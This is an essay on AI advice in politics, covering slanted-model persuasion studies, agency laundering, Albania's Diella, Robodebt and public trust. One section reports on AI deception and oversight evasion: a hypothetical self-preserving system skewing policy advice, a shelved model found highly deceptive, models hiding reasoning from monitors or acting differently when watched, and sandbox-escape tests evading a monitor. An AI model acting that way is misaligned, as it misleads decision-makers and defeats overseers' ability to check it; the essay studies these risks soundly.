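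Steering a system matters only if people act on what it tells them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues tested whether 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, would do so. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral.

In one task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They made a first budget, discussed it with the model and then made a final one. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave most of that money to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0 and welfare by 3.4.

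In the other task, participants discussed political topics that most of them knew little about. The slanted models often moved opinions here too, but not always. The conservative model did not significantly change Republicans' views of policies that conservatives tend to support, probably because Republicans already agreed with them. On policies that liberals tend to support, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one on either group. The neutral model also moved people toward supporting those policies, so a system that its makers consider neutral can still shift opinion.

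Just over half of the people who used a slanted model recognised the slant, but it influenced them about as much as it influenced those who didn't. The experiment was too small to rule out that noticing the slant helped a little. People who said they knew more than average about AI seemed slightly less affected, though that evidence is weak.

The slanted models argued in the same way as the neutral one but stressed different things, such as citizens' safety or a fairer society, and a fact-checker might have found nothing to correct.

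The conversations were short, averaging about five exchanges, and the researchers measured the effect immediately. Nobody had to defend the budget to voters or live with its effects. A real mayor has colleagues and opponents who may push back, but the mayor may also consult the same system every day for years.

### A system with aims of its own

So far, the influence has come from people and institutions, whether or not they intended it. A system could also push its advice towards results that nobody chose. It has aims of its own if it keeps working towards some outcome across different tasks, even when instructed to do something else. It can have such aims without being conscious. They could arise because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and that behaviour may serve a different goal from the one the developer intended.

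For example, a system that had learned to keep itself in use might understate the benefits of policies that restrict AI. It would only need to skew a few forecasts, as someone did with the bus passengers' savings. An outsider who saw the slanted advice couldn't easily tell whether a person had arranged it, whether it came from an unintended slant in the training data, or whether the system was pursuing an aim.

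A weak system with such an aim would probably reveal it. A more powerful one may recognise when someone is testing it, and it can construct arguments that its users can't fully check. Developers also can't assume that each new model will be more honest than the last. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within the limits of a task and at reporting what it had done.

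An AI policy adviser with the faults shown in these results might tell a minister that it had checked twenty studies when it had opened three. The results don't show that the model had a lasting aim, let alone a political one.

One way to catch such behaviour is to monitor the system while it works, often with another AI model that reads its actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

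Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model has to write it down. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to. A minister's staff could therefore read all of a model's written reasoning about the road and still not find what decided its recommendation.

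In another test, the institute told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

The same tests also gave some reassuring results. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, still refused to try in 64 per cent of runs. It escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs, counting those refusals. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and models still struggled to keep content out of reasoning running to tens of thousands of words. The tests show what models can do when told to, but not how often they do it unprompted. 凤凰网 reports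 that the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

OpenAI's decision is partly reassuring too, because its own tests found the problem and the company gave up a planned launch in response. But that depended on the faults appearing during testing. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks.

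A system that only writes advice has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can act for itself. If it had an aim that affected many recommendations, an audit could look for the pattern, but a slant that appeared only in rare, important cases would be much harder to find. If a system distorts its advice on one question in a thousand, an audit of 500 random questions has only about a 39 per cent chance of including a distorted answer, and the auditors would still have to recognise it.

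## How an AI recommendation is used to justify a decision already made

Advice can be useful to a politician even when it doesn't change their decision. A mayor who promised during the election to widen a road may no longer want to know whether that is the best project, but an analysis in its favour would still help to defend it. Legitimation means using advice to make a decision look justified, whether or not it shaped that decision. Governments used human experts' advice this way long before AI.

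### What governments want from experts

A public body may use expert knowledge to solve a problem, to gain authority for itself or to back a position it already holds. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, calls these uses instrumental, legitimizing and substantiating, and argues that each can be recognized by different signs.

| Use | In the city | What an observer would expect to see |
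|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | The mayor wants to know which project would help residents more | Officials study what they need to improve, read the findings closely and don't much care who knows about it |
| Legitimizing | The mayor wants a reputation for modern, evidence-based government | The research has little to do with officials' daily work, but they publicise it widely |
| Substantiating | The mayor wants support for the road | The research follows the points in dispute, and officials publicise the helpful findings without much interest in the methods |

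Boswell expects to see the substantiating use when people disagree about a policy but accept that evidence can settle their disagreement. If residents are arguing about whether bus passengers deserve help more than drivers do, a traffic study will do little to resolve the dispute. A mayor who has a favourable traffic study therefore has a reason to present the whole dispute as one about traffic.

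Boswell's example was the European Commission's department for immigration and asylum. The department could not point to results because national governments carried out most of the policies, and other bodies kept questioning its role, so it had strong reasons to display expertise. Boswell chose it because it was likely to use knowledge this way, so the example shows that governments can do this but not how often they do.

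Experts can also take the blame. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Boswell (2020) wrote in *The return of the expert* that the government appeared to be using scientific advice as an "insurance policy" in case things went wrong.

Officials often want this protection in the form of numbers. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) traces the reasons through the history of American dams. A 1936 law required the Army Corps of Engineers to show that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs. Electricity and railway companies that opposed the Corps' projects attacked its figures, which forced the Corps to spell out its methods. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency both wanted to build the same dam. Under a presidential directive, the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control was supposed to decide who built it,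 but the agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory answers. The fight lasted more than a decade and helped push the government towards uniform methods that left each agency less freedom.

Porter concludes that people insist on impersonal rules when they don't trust whoever is deciding. Economists who calculate by the rules gain influence because everyone assumes they add nothing of their own. He calls this "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence".

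### What AI adds

A human expert's report usually takes weeks or months, so outsiders can often tell if a government commissioned it after making up its mind. A language model can write one between the decision and the press conference. Using a model also costs so little that a mayor could get expert-sounding support for every decision, even minor ones such as where to put a bus stop.

A model seems to have no stake in the answer either. Albania's prime minister made an AI system called Diella a member of his cabinet. Its digital avatar gives speeches, which have included the claim that it has "no personal ambitions or interests", according to the news site Charter 97. If a human adviser made that claim, people would ask about the adviser's employer and clients, but they may forget to ask who controls an AI system.

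The railway companies could attack the Corps' calculation because the Corps had to explain it. A language model's recommendation doesn't follow from a published rule, and even the developer can't fully trace how the model produced it. The recommendation involves as much discretion as a professor's opinion but can look as impersonal as a calculation. Experiments can test whether that makes the public more willing to accept a decision.

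### Agency laundering

Agency laundering means hiding one's responsibility for a decision by passing the decision through a technology or process that others cannot easily question. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, compares it to money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with a legitimate business's takings. In the paper's invented example, the head of a university department can abolish a subject but fears its supporters. She appoints a committee she knows will abolish it, then tells anyone who complains that the committee decided.

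Rubel and colleagues set five conditions that must all hold. One case they test is the Houston, Texas, school district, which set out in 2012 to dismiss its least effective teachers. The district rated teachers with EVAAS, a commercial statistical program (not a language model) that estimates each teacher's contribution from pupils' test results.

| Condition | In Houston |
|---|---|
| Someone is morally responsible for an area of decisions | The district hires and fires its teachers |
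| They give another person, process or thing a causal role in that area | The district used EVAAS scores to decide which teachers to remove |
| They credit it with qualities such as neutrality or reliability | The district said that EVAAS reliably measured pupils' progress |
| This obscures how far they caused the result themselves | Talk of pupils' progress drew attention away from the district's choice to judge teachers by it |
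| They therefore fail to account properly for what happened | The district told teachers they were ineffective, which the scores could not establish |

In the first three years, the district removed 20 to 25 per cent of the teachers whom the program rated ineffective. The American Statistical Association later pointed out that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores such programs use. Teachers couldn't check their own scores, because the company kept its method secret. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes, because it would have had to pay to reanalyse every teacher, which might have changed everyone else's score. The teachers sued, and a court agreed that the district had violated their right to due process.

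The fourth condition is the most debatable here, since the district never hid that it was using the scores. Rubel and colleagues reply, in effect, that the district hid a more important fact, that it had decided to dismiss people for results largely outside their control.

Houston had not picked out the teachers beforehand, so laundering doesn't require a decision already made. A mayor who asks an AI system about the road with an open mind, accepts the answer and tells residents that "the system decided" is laundering too. Even if the decision is a good one, this is wrong because it leaves residents with nobody to ask for the reasons. A government that says nobody could have predicted the system's output similarly avoids giving reasons, because people chose to rely on an unpredictable system and can explain why they did.

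People rely on an adviser honestly when they still take responsibility for their own part in the decision. In a variation on the university example, the head of department wants to abolish the subject and expects any committee to agree, but she appoints one because she believes staff should make such decisions together. Her colleagues can ask why she set up the committee, and her answer will be true.

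Rubel and colleagues cite the case of Eric Loomis as an example of honest reliance. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Loomis after a program called COMPAS rated him likely to reoffend. The judge mentioned the rating but also gave his own reasons, based on Loomis's conduct. The state's supreme court accepted this, and ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. If the judge had merely written that he agreed with the program, Rubel and colleagues would have called it laundering. They admit that he might have thought of his reasons afterwards, to fit the score. A minister could also come up with reasons to fit an AI recommendation, and to outsiders this would look like independent judgement.

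### Mathwashing

Critics use the word "mathwashing" for presenting a choice as objective because mathematics or software produced it. Maciej Cegłowski made a similar charge at a 2016 conference, quoted by Rubel and colleagues, when he compared machine learning to "money laundering for bias". For example, if police have patrolled Black neighbourhoods too heavily for years, a program trained on their arrest records can send more patrols to the same streets even when its calculations are correct, so checking only the calculations won't reveal the problem.

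Mathwashing concerns how an analysis looks, while agency laundering concerns who answers for a decision, and either can happen without the other. The Productivity Commission of New South Wales, an Australian state, projected that technologies such as AI could raise the state's productivity growth to 2.0 per cent a year. In *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*, an opinion article in The Point, Bill Browne writes that the commission's report repeatedly described the modelling as "powered by Faethm AI" without properly explaining what that meant. If he is right, this was mathwashing, but the commission published the projection under its own name, so it didn't escape responsibility for it.

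### The American tariffs of April 2025

For most countries with which the United States had a trade deficit, the tariff formula divided the goods deficit by American imports from that country, then halved the result. If the United States bought $10 billion of goods from a poor country and sold it $2 billion, the $8 billion deficit would be 80 per cent of imports and the tariff would be 40 per cent. As a result, some extremely poor countries that rarely buy American products ended up with high tariffs, which AlgorithmWatch gives as an example of how odd the numbers were.

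This formula matches the chatbots' answers, but the match is weak evidence that officials got it from a chatbot, because it is one of the simplest ways to turn a deficit into a tariff. An official could have thought of it unaided, or the officials and the chatbots could have drawn on the same earlier writing.

Even if a chatbot did supply the formula, the tariffs would be an example of undisclosed AI use rather than of using AI to justify a policy. The administration never mentioned an AI system, so it could not have used an AI recommendation to persuade the public to accept the tariffs.

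### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, asked people to trust an AI system called Diella. It began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's public services website. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). That September, Rama presented Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement, the government's buying from private firms. He said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025).

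Albania's appointment of Diella, a virtual minister, was largely symbolic. The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* explains that the country's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, and DW reported that Prime Minister Rama was directly responsible for Diella. Opposition members of parliament said the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but Fortune (2025) noted that they did not explain how.

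Three months later, anti-corruption prosecutors launched an operation against an alleged criminal network at AKSHI. It led to measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director (Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025)). By August 2026 the prosecutors had investigated 19 of the agency's procurement procedures, together worth up to about €59 million. They allege that officials let a criminal group choose the winners in advance, and that the group used threats and violence against competitors (Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026)).

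The prosecutors have not proved these allegations in court. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in mid-August that they had charged the two officials but not yet indicted them, and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The evidence therefore doesn't support the accusation in Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) that Diella was a smokescreen for embezzlement. An agency under investigation built Diella, but that doesn't show why the government wanted it.

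Some evidence favours Diella. Charter 97 reports that analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited it with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, but still considered Albania's compliance with European Union standards "problematic". It is unclear how they measured this, because eight months later, according to IntelliNews, the government had still not fully set out how Diella would oversee tenders. In September 2026 Rama was still defending the system at the United Nations, saying it made public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)).

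Diella cannot take a bribe, but that guarantees little, because people can bribe those who build it, maintain it or decide which tenders it receives. The case fits Boswell's description of a body seeking authority, since Diella has had wide publicity but only a loose connection to the actual work. No one has identified a policy that Rama chose first and then justified with Diella's advice, though an observer quoted by the Lowy Institute joked about blaming the bot for unpopular decisions.

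### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which involved no language model, is an older example of a government relying on an automated process it should not have trusted. From 2015, a program took the annual income of people on benefits from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported earning each fortnight.

If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no other income, the program would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. The government would then demand repayment of the benefits unless the person could prove the calculation wrong. In 2023, a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, concluded that the program was neither fair nor legal.

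Browne argues in The Point that people decided on Robodebt, that automated data-matching made it possible, and that a "supposedly objective" process replaced human accountability. He adds that even an early version of ChatGPT can spot the flaw in the scheme's logic. The commission found that government lawyers had also doubted the method was legal before the scheme began, so the people behind it might have ignored a better adviser too.

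Robodebt is a precedent for officials relying on an automated process instead of justifying a decision, even when the process is only division. But it made decisions about individuals rather than advising ministers on which policy to adopt.

### Signs that advice is only for show

A closer precedent for AI policy advice comes from Tasmania. The planning minister, Felix Ellis, supported a disputed luxury hotel's bid for special planning status because of the jobs the company said it would create. The state's Treasury questioned the numbers, but the premier's department and the planning office said they had found them "reasonable" after using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Browne doubts that Copilot was equipped for that kind of analysis.

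To tell whether the Tasmanian officials were checking the numbers or trying to justify a decision, an outsider would need to know when they asked Copilot. Advice that arrives after a minister has committed to a project can't have caused the commitment. But timing alone isn't conclusive, because a government may honestly test a decision it has already made, and a minister who asks early may have privately decided even earlier. Consulting the AI is a more informative test if the minister says beforehand what result would change the decision.

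It also matters whether the government has ever published or followed advice that went against its own position. If an independent adviser disagreed with ministers on one question in five, ten recommendations in a row would all agree with them by chance about 11 per cent of the time, and twenty in a row about 1 per cent of the time. A long run of agreement is therefore suspicious, but only if ministers took their positions before asking, because ministers who ask first and then follow the advice will also agree with it every time. In Tasmania, contrary advice existed, and the two offices turned to Copilot for support on the point that Treasury disputed.

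The clearest sign is whether the question allowed more than one answer. The mayor asked how a wider road would help residents, and that question can't produce a recommendation to make buses free. A captured recommendation would have favoured the controller's preferred option regardless of the evidence. Residents who know that a recommendation is captured should therefore be no more or less sure about the road after reading it.

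Anyone with access to the system can test for this by changing the facts. If a tester raises the buses' savings from €20 million to €40 million, above the road's €30 million, and the system still recommends the road, the savings do not decide its advice.

### Whether AI advice is any worse than human advice

A defender of AI advisers could reply that ministers have always quoted friendly professors, so this is no reason to object to AI in particular. Boswell's work supports that reply, and Porter's history suggests that advice sought for political cover can even restrain a government. The railway and electricity companies won few of their disputes over the Corps' figures, but they made it much harder for the Corps to build whatever it liked. A mayor who cites an AI analysis that favours the road gives opponents a similar chance to challenge the plan, provided they can see the analysis.

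AI could also leave a better record than a human adviser. A minister's phone call to a sympathetic economist usually leaves no transcript, while software can store every question, document and draft. An auditor with that record could see when the mayor first asked about the road, how they phrased the question and how many times they tried again.

In practice, much of this record doesn't exist or can't be obtained. AlgorithmWatch cites research finding that officials' undocumented use of AI is already widespread. Redbox, a chatbot the British government built for its own staff, was handling 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025, but the best-known release of a British minister's questions to a chatbot contains only seven questions.

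Human experts can also object when officials misuse their advice. An economist has a reputation to defend and can complain to a newspaper if a minister leaves out her warnings. In Tasmania, the Treasury's doubts became public. Nobody can count on a language model to object when a mayor quotes half of its answer, so duties to disclose the full advice matter more when the adviser is an AI system.

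## Whether people accept a decision more readily because an AI recommended it

A mayor who cites an AI system to defend a decision may hope that residents will find the decision more convincing and blame the mayor less if it goes wrong. Researchers have looked for both effects, mostly with hypothetical situations, and the evidence for either is weak or mixed.

### Whether an AI's name makes an argument more persuasive

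*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested the first effect in its simplest form. In July 2024 the researchers gave 1,601 Americans a short message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that the author was an expert AI model, another that it was a human policy expert, and a third nothing about the author.

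The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling them as written by an AI added only 0.11 points compared with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Naming an AI as the author therefore probably adds less than two points, if it adds anything. Messages labelled as written by a human expert raised support by about one point more than those with the AI label, a gap that could easily be chance. Nearly 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain why it had so little effect.

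The arguments themselves persuaded people, so a well-written case for the road could win over some residents whether or not the mayor mentions who or what wrote it. But Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which few people had firm opinions, and no politician appeared in the messages. Many residents will already have taken sides over the road and will know which side the mayor is on.

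An AI's reputation for neutrality seems to matter more when someone attacks it. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one of these claims with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

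Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read the same message plus details about the politics of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the claim, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Loss of persuasive effect |
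|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| The training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's politics and photograph | 0.86 | 28% |

The confidence interval for the 28 per cent runs from 16 to 40 per cent. The stronger message also cut the share who completely abandoned the claim, from 34 to 22 per cent. A fourth group read a general warning that AI systems can be biased, which made almost no difference. People apparently resisted because they thought the model was on the other side, not because they had learned that it could be wrong. Those who saw the stronger message wrote more, argued back more and became slightly less willing to let politicians use AI to gather information on policy.

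Every group talked to the same model with the same instructions, so the warnings made its arguments less persuasive even though the arguments were no worse. The mayor's opponents could use this tactic against an honest analysis as easily as against a captured one. They might not need to lie, since the researchers used only true statements about Altman, telling Democrats about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and Republicans about his $200,000 donation to Joe Biden's campaign.

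Even so, ChatGPT kept almost three-quarters of its effect after the strongest attack. In the earlier budget experiment by Fisher and colleagues, people who recognised a model's slant were influenced about as much as those who didn't. The difference may be due to timing, since DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people before the conversation, while Fisher's participants had to notice the slant themselves. The warning also said the slant was against the participant's own party.

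### Blame when a decision goes wrong

Many legal scholars and ethicists expect that officials will use algorithms to deflect blame. An official who followed an algorithm's advice can point to it afterwards, while one who rejected good advice has to explain why. If the public accepts this reasoning, people should blame an official less for a mistake made by following an algorithm than for one made without its advice, and more for a mistake made by overruling it.

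American researchers tested this with a story about a judge and a repeat drunk driver. In every version, the judge grants probation, and the driver then causes another drunk-driving accident that kills a pedestrian. The judge decides alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. In some versions the judge follows advice to grant probation, and in others the judge rejects advice to send the driver to prison. A total of 2,765 people, in two samples, rated how much the judge was to blame from 1 to 10.

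People blamed the judge more for agreeing with the algorithm than for deciding alone, by about 9 per cent of the whole scale, or only about 0.8 of a point. They also blamed the judge more for disagreeing with it, by about 6 per cent of the scale. The researchers had predicted that following the algorithm would protect the judge from blame. People blamed the algorithm as well, but that didn't reduce the blame they put on the judge. A probation officer's advice had much the same effect as the algorithm's. Neither the advice nor the judge's response to it changed how likely people were to vote for the judge.

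In March 2022 the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,423 new participants, leaving out the probation officer. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, and no longer statistically significant. The algorithm's advice probably made little difference to blame in this story, and it gave the judge no clear protection.

The average effect in the second experiment was small, but the differences between participants were larger. When the judge overruled the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33 per cent more than people with the least. A mayor who rejects an AI recommendation may therefore anger some residents and please others. Some participants also thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had failed to use their own judgement. This seemed to explain about two-thirds of the small rise in blame for agreeing, though the researchers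 warn that the estimate is not very robust.

One experiment suggests that officials could deflect blame by using AI in their decisions. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information on citizens’ blame*, gave 1,098 Chinese citizens invented cases of administrative errors. Participants blamed the authorities less when an AI had made the decision, or had helped to make it, than when people had made it without AI.

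| | American experiments | Chinese experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge, alone or with advice | People, an AI, or people with an AI's help |
| Whose blame the researchers compared | One judge's | Government authorities' |
| What goes wrong | A driver on probation kills someone | An administrative error |
| Effect of AI on blame | Slight rise or no clear change | Fall |

Part of the explanation may be that the American judge always made the decision. When an AI decides alone, people may feel that no official did anything wrong. But Tao and colleagues also found less blame when the AI only assisted, so this can't be the whole explanation. People may also expect more personal judgement from a judge than from an office that processes thousands of cases. A death may make them less willing to accept excuses than an administrative error does. The countries also differ, including in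 how freely people criticise the government in a survey. Running the same story in both countries would help separate these explanations.

Using an algorithm did not protect the Dutch government from blame. The authorities relied on a biased algorithm to detect fraud in child benefit payments and wrongly accused thousands of families, and the public outcry led the government to resign in 2021. That was an extreme case, with many victims and wide publicity. Ministers might escape blame more easily when the harm is small or hard to trace.

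The American experiments also don't test agency laundering, because participants knew the judge had made the decision. A mayor who tells residents that "the system decided" might escape more blame than the judge did.

### Support for AI in political decisions

People who don't blame a politician for using AI may still not want politicians to use it. For *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024. Respondents rated their support for two uses of AI in politics over the next few years, on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

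| Use of AI | Average in the UK | Average in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Helping members of parliament make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots making decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

All four averages are below the midpoint of 3. Almost half of the British respondents chose the lowest score for AI that only helps, and nearly four in five chose it for AI that takes over the decision.

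Pickering and colleagues explain such caution with a framework from Starke and Lünich, who studied public views on the legitimacy of AI in European Union decision-making. Citizens may accept a decision because they had a say in it (input legitimacy), because the process was open, fair and accountable (throughput legitimacy), or because it produced good results (output legitimacy). A more accurate forecast of bus use can improve the results but gives residents no more say in the choice, so someone who cares mainly about having a say has little reason to accept the road because a better forecaster recommended it.

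Pickering and colleagues cite a British experiment by Horvath and colleagues in which people preferred AI-based public services that were accurate and transparent and offered an easy way to appeal. Support fell when private companies were involved or when it was unclear who would receive the data. This suggests that people would be less likely to support an AI system that advises a cabinet if its supplier were unnamed.

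In both countries, people who trusted the government more were more willing to let AI help members of parliament, but their willingness was more strongly linked to their general view of AI. In the UK, moving from the bottom to the top of a seven-point scale on whether AI has many beneficial uses was associated with about 1.4 points more support, compared with about 0.3 points for trust in government. These correlations don't show that raising trust would raise support, but they suggest that a distrusted government, which most needs an AI's backing, would find it harder to get people to accept AI's help.

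People may be more willing to let an AI make a decision when they distrust the official in charge. In *Ad Machina* (2025), DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the interest rate instead of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Trump had first appointed Jerome Powell, its chair at the time, and Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link him to either party. People were more willing to hand the decision to AI if they learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell.

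According to DiGiuseppe and colleagues, coming to see Powell as an opponent increased support for AI by more than 45 per cent. This estimate covers only people whose view of Powell changed because of the message. Many others probably ignored the message or already had a firm view of him, so the average effect on everyone who read it would be smaller. For example, if the message changed the view of one reader in five, a 45 per cent effect on those readers would average 9 per cent across all readers.

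This experiment gives some support to the worry about legitimation, because AI appealed most to the people a politician most needs to win over, supporters of the other party. But DiGiuseppe and colleagues offered them a way to take a decision away from an opponent, whereas a mayor who cites an AI system keeps the decision and often controls the system too. Opponents who realise this have much less reason to welcome the system's advice. Similarly, in the British survey, trust in government was associated with support for AI that helps politicians but not with support for AI that replaces them.

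Views on AI in government can also change. In 2023 researchers hired more than 1,500 Americans through an online job site and surveyed their opinions three times. Either an algorithm or a human manager assigned each worker to a better-paid or lower-paid task. The workers sorted experts' comments about the benefits of AI, its dangers or, for comparison, the fashion industry.

In a field experiment with real work and real pay, working for an algorithm affected how people did the job but had no detectable effect on their support for AI in public policy. The information in the comments did change their views, even when it contradicted their earlier beliefs, and the change persisted days later. A government could therefore build support for its AI adviser by publicising its successes, and a well-reported failure could destroy that support. However, the experiment measured opinions about AI in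 general, not reactions to a particular decision.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments reproduces the case that worries critics most, in which a politician defends a disputed social policy by citing an AI's recommendation. Researchers could test this directly by showing people three versions of the same announcement, with support from an AI system, from human experts or from nobody, and measuring whether people on each side of the dispute accept the policy. They could also tell half the participants who controls the AI system, to see whether any advantage from its support depends on people not knowing.

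Invented stories also leave out much of what happens in real politics. The judge in the American experiments was a stranger with no party and no record. Residents of a city know their mayor, and over several months they hear what journalists, opponents and neighbours think of the AI's advice. This could weaken the effect of citing an AI, or strengthen it if all the local newspapers repeat that the analysis favoured the road.

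Study participants usually reacted to only one decision. The UAE's Advisor is supposed to comment on everything before the Cabinet, so a small effect could grow as people get used to hearing that the system agrees. Alternatively, people could stop giving weight to its support if it always agrees, or one serious mistake could discredit it.

Most of the systems are also old. The judge experiments took place before ChatGPT existed, and the labelling experiment used a model from 2024. AI systems have since become about as good as professional forecasters, so people may be more impressed by an AI's recommendation than they were then. But AI has also become a more partisan issue, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that this would make an AI's support for a decision less useful.

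### How neutral people think chatbots are

An AI recommendation can make a decision look impartial only to people who think AI is impartial. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. Of the chatbot users they asked, 62 per cent considered chatbots politically neutral, and the rest disagreed about whether chatbots leaned right or left.

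Trust was lower among the 1,099 Americans whom YouGov (2026) asked a broader question that spring. Only 32 per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to "make unbiased decisions", while 56 per cent trusted it not much or not at all. The British figure covers people who had chosen to use chatbots, which probably explains part of the gap. More of the Americans, 47 per cent, trusted AI to provide accurate information, so some people evidently trust an AI's facts but not its judgement.

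Attitudes to governments' own use of AI are similarly cautious. According to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), more than four in ten people across its member countries, most of them rich democracies, believe AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer expect governments to provide proper safeguards. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) notes that many people gave neutral answers or said they didn't know, so their opinions could still change considerably. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that Americans still prefer people to make important decisions, even though 72 per cent of American adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024.

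In August 2026, CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* reported that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. If that were true, politicians would have an obvious reason to cite a chatbot's advice in support of their policies.

The figure comes from the *2025 Global Dialogues Index* by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI. The index draws on seven rounds of online discussions with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Project Liberty's newsletter *Five AI paradoxes* (2026) had already described the findings in February.

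The 58 per cent figure seems to come from one round in May 2025, with just over 1,000 participants. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that round in more detail. In it, 58 per cent of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. These were separate questions, so some people may have trusted both. The share who trusted their chatbot but not elected officials was at least 30 per cent, and would be 58 per cent if nobody trusted both.

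A more direct question in the same round produced a lower figure, with 38 per cent agreeing that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. CleanTechnica also reports that only 3.7 per cent would let an AI make the actual choice.

The participants may not have been typical either. The project recruits them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and holds the discussions online, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. People who join such sessions are probably more comfortable with technology than most.

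Participants were also judging a chatbot they used themselves, not one a government had chosen for them. Across the project's index, 55 per cent trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. A resident who relies on a chatbot at home could likewise judge the mayor's system separately from its owner.

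## How reliance on AI advice moves decisions into fewer hands

Reliance on AI advice can shift power within a government even if nobody plans to seize power and the public never hears about the advice. Officials may stop using their own judgement, separate offices may all consult similar models, staff may lose the skill to check the results, and a leader with AI analysts may need cooperation from fewer people.

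### Officials who follow the recommendation

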